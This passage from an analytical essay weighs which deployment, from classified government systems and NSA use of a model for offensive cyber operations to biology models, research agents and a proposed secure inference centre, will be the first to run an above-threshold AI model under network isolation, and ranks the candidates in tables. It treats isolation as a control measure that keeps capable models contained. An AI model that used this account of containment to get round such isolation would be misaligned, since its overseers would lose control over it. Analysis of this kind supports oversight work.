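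If the systems were air-gapped, the agencies may have installed Mythos on the same network. That would be a sealed deployment of a model above a dangerous-capability threshold, though only for biology. But the agencies could also have opened a temporary connection, or had a connected copy of Mythos examine the software.

An isolated system cannot do some kinds of hacking. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* cites a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for attacks. A model on an isolated machine can search stored copies of foreign software for flaws, but it needs a path to a foreign network to break in.

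In biology, no public example seems to exist of a model above the dangerous-capability threshold doing real work under network isolation. Companies have relied on filters and customer vetting instead. The closest case is the work on biological threats at Los Alamos, which was isolated but used a model below the threshold. Running a newer, above-threshold model on the same machine would meet both conditions.

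### A pilot inference centre

RAND's proposed inference centre would be better isolated than any of these, and it would probably hold an above-threshold model, since few other models would justify the expense. But nobody seems to have built one yet.

National security agencies may also be in no hurry, because they can already put a model on a classified network. Such a network mainly protects the agency's information. The new building would add SL5 protection for the weights, but an agency would wait for the building only if it wanted that protection enough.

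Emergency services have more to gain, because most have no classified network. But their staff work in the field and would want to reach the model from ordinary phones and laptops. A pilot that allowed this over the internet could still protect the weights well, but it would not be a sealed deployment.

### Why government work tolerates isolation better

An agency is not allowed to send its documents to a connected model, so its choice is between a sealed model and no model. Suppose a connected model would save an analyst or a researcher four hours a week, and a sealed model with fewer features would save one. The agency would gain an hour a week for each analyst who used the sealed model, while a laboratory would lose three for each researcher it moved from the connected model to the sealed one.

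Isolation also costs an agency less, because the agency already has guarded buildings, separate networks and staff with clearances. A laboratory would have to acquire all of these and then persuade its researchers to accept them.

The data are usually already on site too. The national laboratories hold decades of archived measurements, and CSIS notes that their supercomputers can generate more by simulating nuclear reactions and weapons effects. A model that helps interpret these data rarely needs current information from the web. It also doesn't need new software every day, whereas a research agent's job is largely to change software.

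Government work can also run on fewer chips. Three laboratories share Venado, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. That is about a fifth of the 13,000 GPUs that the agents of a 1,000-person research organisation might need for inference alone, based on the earlier estimate from OpenAI's spending.

Government users put up with a lot of inconvenience. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, such as the ability to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. The War Department, however, says that users have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. The official's comparison is also one person's estimate about a platform for unclassified work, so it does not measure the effect of isolation.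 Still, few AI researchers would stay on a system that made them anywhere near 12 times slower while a rival offered them a better one.

### The case for a laboratory being first

Classified government deployments can still involve the developer's staff. OpenAI's agreement provides for cleared engineers to help the government and for cleared safety researchers to be involved. Tom's Hardware reports that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers worked inside the NSA to customise Mythos. These arrangements are compatible with network isolation but rule out strict isolation. They also make a classified deployment much like the sealed laboratory in the forecasts, where agents work alongside cleared researchers.

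An AI laboratory also has its newest models before anyone else. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Los Alamos was running it 134 days later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 54 days to reach the secret cloud. Unclassified government work can involve similar delays. The Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified use only after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

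The same delays suggest roughly when the first model over a research threshold will reach a classified network. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with a High rating for self-improvement. If it takes as long as either of those two models did, it will reach a classified network between about 10 January and 31 March 2027. A laboratory that wanted to seal such a model first would have only a few months. Otherwise, the first sealed model with a High rating for self-improvement may be used to summarise intelligence reports rather than to do AI research.

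The delay is sometimes shorter. The NSA had Mythos Preview while it was still closed to the public, and Tom's Hardware describes an executive order that asks companies to offer the government their leading models 30 days before others get them. Companies would still have the models earlier, while they trained and tested them.

Having a model before governments do helps a laboratory run the first isolated system only if it also isolates the model first. So far, companies have isolated new models mainly for testing and training, and have put them to work on connected systems. Governments' delay of several months in getting models therefore makes little difference as long as laboratories are not trying to isolate their agents.

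A single system could eventually be both kinds of candidate. CSIS points to a provision in the 2025 budget law that calls for "self-improving AI models", meaning that models trained on discoveries at the national laboratories would help design further experiments. If a laboratory did this on a classified machine, the first sealed research agent could belong to the government. But the provision is about science in general, and much of the work could happen on unclassified systems.

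### Ranking the candidates

| Candidate | Cut off from outside networks? | Above a threshold? | Doing real work? | Since when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | Very probably | No | Yes | August 2025 |
| Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 on AWS's secret cloud | Probably | Probably, in biology and chemistry | Available, with no users named | November 2025 |
| ChatGPT on Maven | Probably | Probably, in biology | Yes | Some time in 2026 |
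| Mythos at US intelligence agencies | Unclear | Yes for Mythos 5, in biology | Yes | April 2026 for Mythos Preview |
| Restricted model for biology | No known case | Yes | Yes, for connected customers | No sealed use known |
| Secure inference pilot | Yes, by design | Probably | No | Not built, as far as is known |
| Research agents at OpenAI | No | Yes, including AI research since November 2026 | Yes | No sealed use known |

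If isolation means network isolation, models on classified government computers are the strongest candidates, because they have probably met every condition already. Hacking models rank second, since the exercise on classified systems may also have met every condition. Biology models rank third, because Los Alamos already does suitable work on a suitable machine and would need only a newer model.

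Research agents rank fourth, just ahead of the inference pilot. A laboratory already has the chips, the code and the agents, and could close its outside links sooner than anyone could design, verify and construct a new building for the pilot. The ranking is close because a laboratory has strong reasons to leave its agents connected, whereas nothing will prevent the model from being sealed inside the pilot once it is built.

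How strict isolation changes the order depends on how long it lasts. An agency could give a model a batch of documents in the evening, fix its computing allowance, and read the summaries in the morning. If one night counts as isolation, systems on classified computers still come first. To run in isolation for several weeks, a model needs work that does not go out of date and that it can check without asking anyone.

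| Place | Network isolation | Strict isolation for several weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models on classified government computers | Hacking models that search stored code |
| 2 | Hacking models | Models that analyse archived data on classified computers |
| 3 | Biology models | Research agents with a fixed list of jobs and an automatic score |
| 4 | Research agents | Biology models |
| 5 | Secure inference pilot | Secure inference pilot |

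Hacking models move into first place because they can search stored code for flaws without outside data, and a program can often confirm whether a flaw is real. Isolation hurts intelligence analysis more, because reports lose value within days and analysts want to ask follow-up questions. Classified computers fall only one place because archived scientific data would stay useful.

For a similar reason, research agents become more likely than biology models to be first. They can run their experiments on chips inside the building, while a biology model usually needs people to test its ideas in a laboratory. But this holds only if the research is as easy to score as the NanoGPT speedrun. An agent that had to choose its own questions or ask for more computing power would again be less likely to be first than a biology model.

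The inference pilot remains the least likely of these systems to be first, even though it would have the strongest barriers around it. It exists to answer people's questions, so a ban on contact with people would leave it with almost nothing to do.
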